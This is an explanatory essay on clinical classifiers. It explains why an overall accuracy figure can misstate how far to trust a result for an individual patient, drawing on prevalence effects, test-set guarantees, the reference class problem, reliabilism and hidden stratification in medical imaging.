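# Overall accuracy and reliability for the patient at hand in clinical classifiers

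## What a classifier's accuracy figure measures

A clinical classifier is a computer model that assigns a patient to a category, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, using an X-ray, laboratory values or other data. Developers commonly summarize its performance with one number, overall accuracy, the share of test cases it labels correctly. This practice is also common well beyond medicine. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of classification studies in which some 97% of the reported results were error rates, which are 100% minus the accuracy.

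A classifier's accuracy figure is the share of cases it labeled correctly in one particular collection. Suppose a colleague tells a physician that a model for reading chest X-rays is "92% accurate". The developers built the model on X-rays of children, but the physician's patient is an adult. The physician may well misread the figure as a 92% chance that the model is right about this patient.

Chumbita, Cillóniz and colleagues (2020), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Improve the Management of Pneumonia*, describe one such model, a neural network that Kermany and colleagues published in 2018. The developers used 5,232 chest images of children from two centres in Guangzhou, China, tested the network on 624 images and reported an accuracy of 92.8%. About three quarters of the 5,232 images showed pneumonia, almost certainly a higher share than among children X-rayed at an ordinary clinic. Such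 models have since become easy to build. *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs* reports that a commercial platform trained one in a little over two hours, without the researchers programming a neural network, and that the model correctly labelled 97% of the normal test images and 99% of the pneumonia images.

### From a score to a two-by-two table

Developers collect a training set of patients whose diagnoses they already know, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its output fits those diagnoses well. The developers set aside other patients with known diagnoses as a test set. For each patient, the model produces a score, often a probability of disease. The classifier then turns the score into a label by flagging patients who score above a threshold and clearing the rest.

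*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through a real example, the ADNEX model, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients, and a later study tested it on 894 other women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which follows from a medical judgement that up to nine unnecessary advanced operations are acceptable for each advanced operation on a woman who has cancer. At this threshold the results were as follows.

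| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk of 10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Cleared (risk below 10%) | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

All the usual measures of a yes-or-no classifier come from these four counts.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | share of all patients with the correct label | (414 + 296) / 894 | 79% |
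| Sensitivity | share of diseased patients flagged | 414 / 434 | 95% |
| Specificity | share of healthy patients cleared | 296 / 460 | 64% |
| Positive predictive value | share of flagged patients who have the disease | 414 / 578 | 72% |
| Negative predictive value | share of cleared patients who do not have it | 296 / 316 | 94% |

(Here "healthy" only means free of the disease in question; the women with benign tumours were still awaiting surgery.)

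Sensitivity and specificity measure how likely a label is given the true diagnosis. The physician knows the label and wants the diagnosis, so the predictive values are closer to the clinical question, as Van Calster and colleagues point out. Accuracy combines the patients with and without cancer and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A classifier that made the opposite errors on these 894 women, with 20 false alarms and 164 missed cancers, would also have an accuracy of 79%, but no surgeon would consider the two classifiers equivalent. Hand and colleagues argue that for most problems one kind of mistake is more serious than the other, which makes accuracy a poor guide even when the question isn't about a particular patient.

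Two further measures need the scores themselves, because the table records only which side of the threshold each patient fell on. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. ADNEX reached 0.91, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures how well a classifier ranks pairs of patients and involves no threshold, so an AUC of 0.91 does not mean "right 91% of the time". GoodScience's *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018) calls it "something like accuracy, but not accuracy", and notes that a pair with risks of 0.19 and 0.17 counts as much as a pair with 0.9 and 0.2.

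Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of a hundred patients each given a 20% risk, about twenty should have the disease. ADNEX was less well calibrated than its AUC might suggest. The study found 434 malignant tumours, 23% more than the roughly 353 predicted by summing the model's probabilities. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91 but make even the women at highest risk appear to be safe.

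Accuracy can fall when a model improves. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the ADNEX probabilities to fit the new patients, which improved calibration. The correction raised the estimated risks, so more women crossed the 10% threshold. Sensitivity rose, but specificity and overall accuracy fell. A 10% threshold is meant to allow many false alarms, but accuracy counts each one as much as a missed case.

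### The same accuracy at two levels of prevalence

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the weights are the shares of diseased and healthy patients in the test set:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, accuracy is 90% at any prevalence, but the positive predictive value still changes with prevalence. It is about 79% in a ward where 30% of patients have the disease, and about 22% in a screening clinic where 3% have it.

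| | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 270 | 27 |
| Diseased and cleared | 30 | 3 |
| Healthy and flagged | 70 | 97 |
| Healthy and cleared | 630 | 873 |
| Accuracy | 900 / 1,000 = 90% | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 270 / 340 = 79% | 27 / 124 = 22% |
| Negative predictive value | 630 / 660 = 95% | 873 / 876 = 99.7% |

About four in five flags are correct in the ward, but only slightly more than one in five are correct in the screening clinic, where the small error rate among healthy people applies to so many of them. A physician who heard "90% accurate" in both places would be far too confident in a flag in the clinic and somewhat too doubtful of a clearance there. The rarer the condition, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. Hand and colleagues describe a card-fraud system with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. One transaction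 in a thousand is fraudulent, so 91% of the transactions the system flags are legitimate.

In the screening clinic, a rule that cleared everybody without looking at any data would be right for 970 of the 1,000 people. Its accuracy would be 97%, higher than the classifier's 90%, but it would miss every case of disease.

When sensitivity and specificity differ, accuracy also depends on the proportion of patients in the test set who have the disease. With the sensitivity and specificity in the ADNEX table, accuracy would be about 67% in a population where only 10% of tumours were malignant, compared with 79% in the study. All these calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across populations, which is a simplification. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* states the underlying assumption that disease status is the only thing that affects the test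 result. If age or disease severity also affects the result, sensitivity and specificity will vary with the mix of patients, and the physician cannot correct the accuracy figure by substituting the local prevalence.

Classifiers that report probabilities have the same problem, because those probabilities incorporate the prevalence in the population used to build the model. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, give a hypothetical breast imaging case with two categories, "probably benign" and "low suspicion". A model built where the two occur in a ratio of 90 to 10 reports a 70% probability of "probably benign" for one examination. If a clinic uses the same model where the ratio is 60 to 40, the correct probability of "probably benign" for the identical image is 28%, so "low suspicion" is more likely.

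### What a held-out test guarantees

In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain how statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well models carry over from known cases to new ones, gives a precise but limited justification for trusting test results. The theory treats patients as random draws from a probability distribution, which can be pictured as an endless supply of patients of the same kind, gathered in the same way. A classifier's accuracy is the probability that it labels the next patient drawn correctly. Developers cannot observe that probability, but the success rate on a test set is an unbiased estimate of it and is unlikely to be far off if the test set is large.

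One standard result of this type is Hoeffding's inequality. For a test set of N independent cases, the probability that the observed success rate differs from the true accuracy by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). With 624 test images, the number in the Guangzhou study, the chance of being off by five percentage points or more is at most about 9%. With 2,000 images it would be below one in 10,000. (Several images of the same child are not independent draws, so the real assurance may be weaker than the count of images suggests.)

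The guarantee holds only if the developers did not use the test cases to choose the model. If they try twenty versions on the same test set and keep the best, its score will tend to overstate its accuracy on new patients. Strictly, a test set should be used only once, and the patients reserved for it cannot be used for training. Separate test cases are needed because a flexible model can fit its training data without finding any useful pattern. Grote and colleagues mention that a deep neural network trained on pure noise will fit the noise very well and then fail on new cases.

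The other condition is that future patients come from the same distribution as the test patients. Developers often create a test set by splitting one collection at random. The platform in the code-free pneumonia study did this, dividing the images 80-10-10 into training, validation and test sets. A random split almost guarantees that the condition holds, but only for further images from the same source. Statisticians call such a test internal validation. External validation, as in the ADNEX study, uses patients from another place, period or setting and estimates accuracy for patients of that kind.

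The theory guarantees nothing about patients outside the distribution the test set was drawn from. The physician's patient is an adult and the test set came from a population of children, so testing more children would only give a more precise estimate of the average accuracy for children. The model might read adult X-rays nearly as well or much worse, and the physician cannot tell which from the 92% figure. Populations can differ in the patients, the equipment or how the disease presents, and researchers call all such differences distribution shift.

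Even for a child from the right population, the guarantee covers only an average over draws. Errors can still be much more common among some kinds of children than others.

### Senses of "reliability"

People who want more than an accuracy figure often ask whether a classifier is reliable, but "reliable" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

Forecasters and statisticians use "reliability" to mean calibration, and they call a plot of predicted against observed frequencies a reliability diagram. Calibration is a property of groups. Humpherys and Jones give the extreme example of a model that reports the population's prevalence to every patient, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one patient from another. A stricter standard would require the probabilities to match the observed frequencies for every combination of patient features, but Van Calster and colleagues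 consider that unachievable in practice.

In the study of measurement, reliability usually means repeatability, or whether a patient gets the same result when measured again. A classifier could be reliable in this sense and still be wrong about the patient each time.

Computational reliabilism, a philosophical position that Durán and Jongsma applied to medical AI in 2021, holds that users are justified in trusting a model with a history of correct outputs. Grote and colleagues list the safeguards that its defenders also ask for, including formal validation, tests under varied conditions and the judgement of relevant experts. A good record does count in a model's favour, but it comes from particular patients, and a long run of correct readings in a children's hospital does not show whether the model is reliable for an adult.

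Some computer scientists use "reliability" to mean the trustworthiness of a single prediction. Schulam (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, calls this pointwise reliability and estimates how much a prediction would change if the model had been trained on different data. A large change suggests that the prediction may be unreliable, but a small change is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. If the training data include only children, every resample will too, so the resulting models could agree about an adult and all be wrong. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) makes a related point with an artificial data set of red and blue points, where the overall accuracy is sound because the test sample comes from the same distribution as the training data. The prediction for one new point deserves trust because all the neighbouring points have the predicted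 colour. The predictions for two other points do not deserve trust, but standard techniques for expressing a model's uncertainty failed to identify them.

From here on, reliability means how often the classifier is right for patients like the one in question, under the conditions in which the physician uses it. This is a frequency, so in principle it can be measured by counting. Which patients count as "like" this one is open to dispute, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. On any reasonable choice, though, the relevant cases for this physician are adults X-rayed in a similar setting and, if the model has flagged the patient, adults it has flagged. The 92% figure was calculated without any such cases.

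## Why an average does not settle how far to trust one result

A physician who hears that a classifier is "92% accurate" and becomes 92% confident in its result has made the following inference.

1. The classifier is right in 92% of cases.
2. This output is one of its cases.
3. So the classifier is 92% likely to be right here.

Logicians call this a statistical syllogism. A known share of some class has a property, an individual belongs to the class, and so the individual has the property with a probability equal to that share. The class is called the reference class, and here it consists of the classifier's cases. This reasoning usually works, as when a passenger boards a plane expecting to land safely because almost all flights do. But the premises can stop supporting the conclusion even while they remain true. If the passenger sees an engine on fire, it is still true that almost all flights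 land safely and that this is a flight, but those two facts are no longer enough reason to expect a safe landing.

### The missing premise

A physician who receives a flag in the screening clinic described earlier could argue in either of two ways:

- 90% of the classifier's outputs are correct, and this is one of its outputs, so it is 90% likely to be correct.
- 22% of the classifier's flags are correct, and this is one of its flags, so it is 22% likely to be correct.

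Every premise is true, yet the conclusions conflict. The 22% is plainly the better guide, because the physician knows that the output is a flag and that flags have a different success rate. The argument for 90% needs a further premise, which is false in this case: nothing known about the patient picks out a class with a different success rate. (What is "known about the patient" includes the output itself and the circumstances of the examination.)

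A classifier's average accuracy is a reasonable guide to how far to trust one result when nothing else is known about the patient. The statistical guarantee from a held-out test is likewise about the next patient drawn at random, before anyone knows who it is. A physician at the bedside already knows the patient's age, symptoms and history.

Sometimes the physician has good reason to think that a known feature, such as the patient's surname, makes no difference, and can go on using the average. More often the feature might well matter, and nobody has measured how the classifier performs on patients who have it. The physician then can't rely on the average and has no other figure to use instead. For example, if the classifier's overall success rate is 92%, a physician who doesn't know the rate among patients with heart failure can't assume that it is also 92%.

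The adult patient reveals a more basic fault in premise 2. In premise 1, "cases" means X-rays of children from the Guangzhou collection or, at most, of other children like them. In premise 2, it means any image given to the classifier. If "cases" keeps its original meaning, premise 2 is false for an adult and the argument fails at that step. For a child from Guangzhou, premise 2 would be true, and only the missing premise would be in doubt.

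### Venn, Reichenbach and the choice of a class

The logician John Venn described the underlying difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every individual has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Venn's example was the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen, fifty-year-old men and people with consumption have different survival rates, and Smith belongs to all three groups.

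The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class and proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. This rule is clear when the classes are nested. If a hospital has good figures for all adults and for adults over seventy, a physician with an eighty-year-old patient should use the figures for adults over seventy.

The rule gives no advice when the classes merely overlap. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define the problem by this situation. A person belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome F has different frequencies in them:

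Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂)

A philosophical puzzle about a rodeo illustrates the problem. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of those present were former Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout, attended. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Reichenbach's rule rules out the 99% figure but gives no basis for choosing between the other two. Reichenbach held that in such cases no inference may be drawn and the only course is to gather statistics on people who belong to both groups, but there are none to gather here because Alfred is the only such person.

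Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies does not avoid the reference class problem. On his account, the problem affects every theory of probability that is informative enough to constrain people's reasoning and decisions.

### Sound models that disagree about one patient

The choice of reference class can greatly change a patient's estimated risk. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) collects medical examples, the best documented of which is from intensive care. In 1995 Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models that predict death in hospital, APACHE II and MPM II, to the same 11,320 patients. The models were about equally well calibrated and equally good at ranking patients, and their average predictions differed by only one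 percentage point. But the two predictions differed by 10 to 20 points for 19.1% of patients and by more than 20 points for another 19.8%.

Both models were working properly, but APACHE II uses 12 risk factors and MPM II uses 13, and they share only three: coma, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and blood oxygen level. Each model in effect compares the patient with a different set of earlier patients. Stern also cites a study that applied four models of death after a heart attack to 40,830 patients. The models had similar validity but agreed poorly about individuals. Some of the other comparisons in the review are weaker evidence, since the models compared were not always equally good.

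Stern shows with a small example that such disagreement would arise even without statistical noise. Three of six patients will have a heart attack. A method divides the six into two groups of three, with two heart attacks in the "high-risk" group and one in the "low-risk" group. There are nine ways to do this (three choices for the pair with heart attacks in the high-risk group, times three for the patient without one). All nine methods have identical calibration and discrimination, yet every patient is in the high-risk group under some methods and in the low-risk group under others. A patient who will have a heart attack is in the high-risk group under six methods and in the low-risk group under three.

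These examples concern the risk of an event, but the physician wants to know whether a classifier is right. A flag is correct exactly when the flagged patient has the disease, so the chance that it is correct depends on the comparison group, just as the risks in these examples do.

The disagreement also affects treatment. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a comparison of three validated scores for coronary heart disease. Guidelines favoured aspirin for people at high risk but not for those at low risk. For at least 60% of those who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the physician used.

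Stern concludes that a patient has no single true risk, and quotes the mathematician Richard von Mises, who called the idea of such a number "total nonsense". The evidence supports the weaker claim that calibration and discrimination, measured across a population, cannot identify such a number even if one exists. That is enough to undermine a physician's use of overall accuracy to judge how far to trust one patient's result, because overall accuracy is also measured across a population and provides even less information than those two measures.

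### Reliable over what range?

Philosophers who study justified belief have met the same difficulty. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly yields true beliefs. The theory seems to fit classifiers well. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, notes that someone who believes whatever a classifier reports will be right as often as the classifier is across the relevant situations.

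It is hard to say which process is the "relevant" one. Suppose the classifier flags the adult patient and the physician comes to believe that the patient has pneumonia. The physician formed this belief by trusting a computer, but also by trusting a chest X-ray classifier, trusting this classifier, and trusting this classifier about an adult. Each description is accurate, and each has its own success rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the relevant description the generality problem. It is the reference class problem applied to ways of forming beliefs.

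Once we have settled the description, we still have to decide which uses to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, across all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations linked to the one at hand. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that an AI system is typically reliable over a substantial local range but unreliable over all possible inputs. If every possible input counted, a physician could never be justified in relying on the pneumonia classifier, even for a child in Guangzhou, because the possible inputs include adults, blurred images and holiday photographs.

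Buijsman proposes keeping the same description of the process, trusting the classifier, for every patient, but counting its successes over a narrower range of cases. As Grote and colleagues summarize the proposal, a measure of similarity fixes the range, which must be wide enough to show that the link between this input and a correct output is not accidental. Buijsman argues that existing solutions to the generality problem do not allow a finer description of the process, such as "trusting the classifier about a child". A physician who reads the label on the screen and accepts it does the same thing whoever the patient is.

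This is close to what the physician needs, because it allows the classifier to be a good source of beliefs about some patients and a bad one about others. But the proposal relies on a measure of similarity, and choosing that measure is as hard as choosing a reference class.

Computers can calculate how similar two images are, but that similarity may have little medical relevance. Vandenburgh gives two examples when discussing how to compare real and hypothetical situations. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, a new X-ray can differ greatly from the old one pixel by pixel, although nothing medically important has changed. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of one from a patient with Covid, the images are identical even though only one of the patients has Covid. Someone who knows the disease and the classifier's weaknesses has to decide which differences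 between patients matter.

### Accuracy without knowledge

Vandenburgh's stronger criticism of accuracy is that even a reliable classifier may leave its user without knowledge. The leading example is a Covid detector modelled on work by DeGrave and colleagues in 2021. Its developers took X-rays of patients with Covid from one public collection and X-rays of patients without it from another. The two collections differed in irrelevant ways, including how much space appeared above the patient's shoulders, and the model learned to use that difference. It scored very well in testing, but when it labels a patient correctly, it may do so because of how the patient was standing.

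Philosophers have long argued that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock showing 8:14, when it happens to be 8:14, has a true belief and good grounds for it, since clocks are usually right, but doesn't know the time. Vandenburgh's explanation is that the belief isn't safe, where a safe belief is one that is true in all similar situations in which the person would hold it. Had the person looked a minute later, they would have formed the same belief and been wrong.

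The case of the Blue Bus company illustrates the same point about statistics. The company runs 80% of the buses in a city, and an unidentified bus causes a crash. Blaming the company is right four times in five, but courts and most philosophers consider its market share insufficient evidence because it has no direct connection with this crash. A classifier's outputs can also lack a connection with the patient. The rule that cleared everybody in the screening clinic was nearly always right, but its outputs did not depend on anyone's health.

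A model can be safe even if it uses an irrelevant feature. Vandenburgh constructs a model that must report whether x is 0 or 1, but also receives an irrelevant input y, which is also 0 or 1. The model calculates z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if z is above 0.5. When x and y are both 1, y affects z, and a program for explaining the output could reasonably highlight it. But the model is safe because its answer is right for every combination of x and y. Evidence that a model uses an odd feature is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model's outputs are untrustworthy.

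How far to trust a result can depend as much on where the classifier is used as on the patient's features. A detector might separate Covid patients from healthy people well but label SARS as Covid. This hardly matters in most hospitals, but in a hospital with many SARS patients, all its Covid labels are unsafe to rely on, including the correct ones, because any patient with that label could easily have been a SARS patient.

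Vandenburgh holds that people should act on a classifier's output without further inquiry only if they are in a position to know that it is correct. But physicians often act on a risk without claiming to know the diagnosis, as a surgeon does when following the 10% threshold for ovarian tumours. Grote and colleagues also question whether such conditions on knowledge fit the best practice of statisticians. The SARS example still holds despite both doubts, because it can be restated as a frequency. The share of Covid labels that are correct has changed in that hospital, and a figure from elsewhere does not reflect that change.

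### Computational reliabilism and its critics

Many physicians will never learn which features a classifier uses, but Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that physicians can still be justified in trusting it. Durán and Jongsma reject the common assumption that trust requires transparency, usually in the form of a second program that displays what the classifier responded to. They argue that this only moves the problem, because the second program may be just as opaque. Someone using a heat map laid over an X-ray, for example, still needs a reason to believe that it shows what the classifier did. As computational reliabilists, they therefore look for grounds for trust outside the algorithm, such as its record.

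Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, groups these grounds into three kinds: the technical robustness of the system, its place in scientific practice, and its acceptance through debate among researchers and the public. Durán is a leading defender of judging classifiers by their reliability, but does not think a high score is enough to justify a belief. In 2016, computer scientists trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and it reached an AUC of 0.95. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal from facial traits, however well the network sorts the photographs. (Durán misreads the AUC as the share of photographs correctly classified, but the argument doesn't depend on this.)

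Vandenburgh considers the theory too weak because it treats a model's dependence on the wrong features as harmless until accuracy suffers. Grote and colleagues suspect that the theory is circular. Two of its safeguards, a record of proper use and the trust of experts, presuppose a field with settled standards for using such models. In medicine those standards are still in dispute, partly because the models have unsettled them, so the theory may assume the assurance it was supposed to provide.

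The pneumonia classifier could pass every safeguard on evidence about children alone, so the more pressing difficulty for the physician with the adult patient is again whether the evidence covers adults. Durán accepts that the importance of each indicator depends on the context of use, but leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict. Durán and Jongsma add that a trustworthy result is necessary but not sufficient to justify treatment, which also requires deliberation about what is desirable.

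A newer version of reliabilism is modeled on drug testing. Physicians prescribe many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, relying on a sequence of trials to show that the drugs work. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, propose that developers build up the warrant for a medical classifier through a similar process. The comparison suits the problem of range, since physicians already ask whom a drug trial enrolled, and few would use a trial in children to settle the dose for an adult.

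### If every patient belongs to many classes

A defender of the 92% figure can use the reference class problem to argue for the overall average. If every patient belongs to countless classes, each with its own frequency, then no figure is the right one, and we might as well use the average, which is at least based on many cases.

Hájek distinguishes the metaphysical problem of what the probability of a single case really is from the epistemological problem of which probability should guide a person's beliefs. He removes the metaphysical problem by treating every probability as conditional. There is a probability of pneumonia given the classifier's flag, and another given the flag and the patient's age, but no unconditional probability. Stern similarly recommends speaking of the probability of a heart attack "given the Framingham risk factors". Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem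 remains.

Some of these figures are better guides than others. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores mean better predictions. In the screening clinic, a physician who gives every output a 90% chance of being correct will score 0.090. Another who gives flags a 22% chance of being correct and clearances a 99.7% chance will score about 0.024. Both use true frequencies, but the second does much better by using narrower classes.

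If a class makes up a share μ of all patients, and the predictions for it are too high or too low by b on average, correcting them by b lowers the overall Brier score by μb². Dividing patients into smaller classes therefore improves the predictions whenever the frequency of the outcome differs between those classes and the physician knows the frequency in each.

That condition eventually fails, because narrow classes contain few patients. Suppose the classifier is right for 80% of some group, 12 points below its average of 92%. An estimate from n patients in the group has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 / n, while using the average instead has a squared error of 0.12². The group's own figure therefore has the smaller expected error from about 12 patients upwards. If the true rate were 89%, three points below the average, it would take about 110 patients. A physician seldom knows the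 gap in advance, so there is no fixed minimum size for a class. However, large differences show up even in small samples, and they are the most likely to harm a patient.

Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, argues that when a class has too little data, one can often derive a precise estimate for it from the frequency in a wider class, and then reason from the narrower one. A physician might assume, for example, that children with asthma resemble children in general until evidence suggests otherwise. This works only if the wider class contains the narrower one. Adults are not a subset of children, so the 92% is not even a provisional estimate for them. The objection fails for the same reason, because it depends on the average coming from one of the many classes the patient belongs to, and this patient is not in that class.

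### Reconciling conflicting estimates

Overlapping classes remain a problem, as do sound models that disagree, but the disagreement can be useful. In Stern's example, suppose patients 4, 5 and 6 will have heart attacks. One method puts patients 4, 5 and 1 at high risk, and another puts 4, 6 and 2 at high risk. The methods agree only on patient 4, whom both put at high risk and who will have a heart attack, and patient 3, whom both put at low risk and who won't. Together, the two methods define narrower classes than either does alone.

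Roth and Tolbert describe Reconcile, a general procedure they developed with Weinstein for exploiting disagreement. It takes two models that predict the same event and a tolerance ε, such as 10 percentage points.

1. Find the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share ε of all patients, stop.
2. Separate those for whom the first model predicts the higher risk from those for whom the second does. At least one of these groups contains a share of ε/2 or more of all patients.
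3. Compare both models' average predictions for that group with the observed frequency. The averages differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than ε/2.
4. Correct that model for the group and start again.

The μb² rule implies that each correction lowers a model's Brier score by at least about ε³/8. The score cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must end.

In the intensive-care data, the two models' predicted risks of death differed by more than 10 points for 38.9% of the 11,320 patients, or about 4,400 people. For at least 2,200 of them, the same model gave the higher risk, and the death rate in that group cannot match both models' predictions. A model can be well calibrated over the whole population and still be wrong about this group, because errors in other patients can cancel out the error here. A hospital with the records could find out which model was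 wrong and correct it.

When the procedure ends, the two models differ by more than ε for at most a share ε of patients, with high probability, and neither predicts worse than it did at the start. Roth and Tolbert estimate that reaching agreement to within 5 points for 95% of patients would take about 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records, if the models are fairly good to begin with. The estimate leaves out constant factors, so the real requirement could be larger. They conclude that two equally well-supported models cannot keep disagreeing substantially about a substantial share of a population, because the data will always provide evidence against at least one of them.

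A single patient may be among the 5% on whom the two models still differ. Even when the models agree, both may be wrong about a small group that nobody has examined.

Chang and colleagues want to extend the procedure to estimates of how much a treatment helps different kinds of patients, and they make the bolder claim that it solves the reference class problem. They rely on the statistician Philip Dawid's result that if two sets of forecasts both match the observed frequencies in every group that the available information can define, they must be essentially identical in the long run. But this result requires unlimited data, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data many different models can pass every check.

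A related method, multicalibration, takes a list of patient classes and adjusts one model until its average prediction matches the observed frequency in each class. This is a weaker requirement than matching the frequency for every combination of patient features. The method can handle long lists because the amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. It also needs more data the rarer the rarest class is, roughly in proportion to a power of one divided by that class's frequency. A hospital could put "adults" on the list for the pneumonia classifier, but a collection of children's X-rays contains no adults, so the method would have no data for adjusting predictions in that class.

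## How a good average hides a group with poor results

Even when a test set includes patients like the one in question, its overall accuracy may reveal little about them. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies in the separate groups, weighted by each group's share of the test cases:

overall accuracy = share₁ × accuracy₁ + share₂ × accuracy₂ + …

Suppose a test set contains 900 children and 100 older patients, and a classifier labels 95% of the children and 60% of the older patients correctly. It is right 855 + 60 = 915 times, so its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A clinic that sees only older patients will get 60% accuracy.

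The smaller a group is, the less the average limits how bad its results can be. If overall accuracy is 91.5%, a group that makes up half the test set must have accuracy of at least 83%, because with anything lower, the overall figure would fall below 91.5% even if every result in the other half were correct. For a group that makes up 10% of the test set, the minimum is 15%. If a group makes up less than 8.5%, the classifier could be wrong about every patient in it.

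A developer who chooses between models by overall accuracy can make results worse for a group that already has poor ones. If a new version is right for 97% of the children but only 50% of the older patients, its overall accuracy rises to 92.3%. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, warn that the larger subsets of a test set can dominate any of the common measures. Sensitivity, for example, is also an average across groups, weighted by each group's share of the diseased patients.

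### A pooled AUC can exceed the AUC in every group

Overall accuracy always lies between the accuracy in the best group and the accuracy in the worst. The overall AUC can fall outside the range of the group AUCs, because it compares pairs of patients, and many pairs include patients from different groups.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 young patients and 50% of 1,000 old patients have a disease. A score based only on age gives every old patient the same high value and every young patient the same low value. The AUC is the share of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient in which the diseased patient has the higher score, with each tie counted as half.

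| Pair | Number of pairs | Higher score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased old, healthy young | 500 × 950 = 475,000 | diseased patient | 475,000 |
| Diseased old, healthy old | 500 × 500 = 250,000 | tie | 125,000 |
| Diseased young, healthy young | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | tie | 23,750 |
| Diseased young, healthy old | 50 × 500 = 25,000 | healthy patient | 0 |
| Total | 797,500 | | 623,750 |

The pooled AUC is 623,750 / 797,500, or about 0.78, but within each age group it is 0.5, no better than chance. Age is a legitimate predictor here, and the score would help someone sort patients of different ages. But it would not help a physician in a geriatric clinic distinguish between patients, because they would all get the same score.

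Something similar can happen by accident when researchers combine image collections. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes an audit of a pooled set of eye photographs covering seven categories. The images of diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes, came from a source that stored images 1,024 pixels wide, while the images in the other six categories were 512 pixels wide. A rule based only on width correctly identified whether an image belonged to the diabetic retinopathy category in 11,221 of 11,223 cases. Like the Covid detector, a model tested on this pool could score very well by recognizing where an image came from, but that would not help in a clinic where one camera takes all the photographs.

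### Hidden stratification

Evaluators can calculate a group's accuracy only if they know which patients belong to it. Test sets often record only the diagnosis, and one diagnosis can cover patients whose images look different. A model can then perform poorly on a subgroup that the labels don't mark, without the average showing it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

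Their best-known example is pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and may make it collapse. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The researchers examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, each labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a drain, and 80% had one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The positive predictive value was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

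The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the model performed worst on the patients who most needed a correct diagnosis. The test set included untreated patients, but they made up only a fifth of the pneumothorax cases and were not labeled as a separate group.

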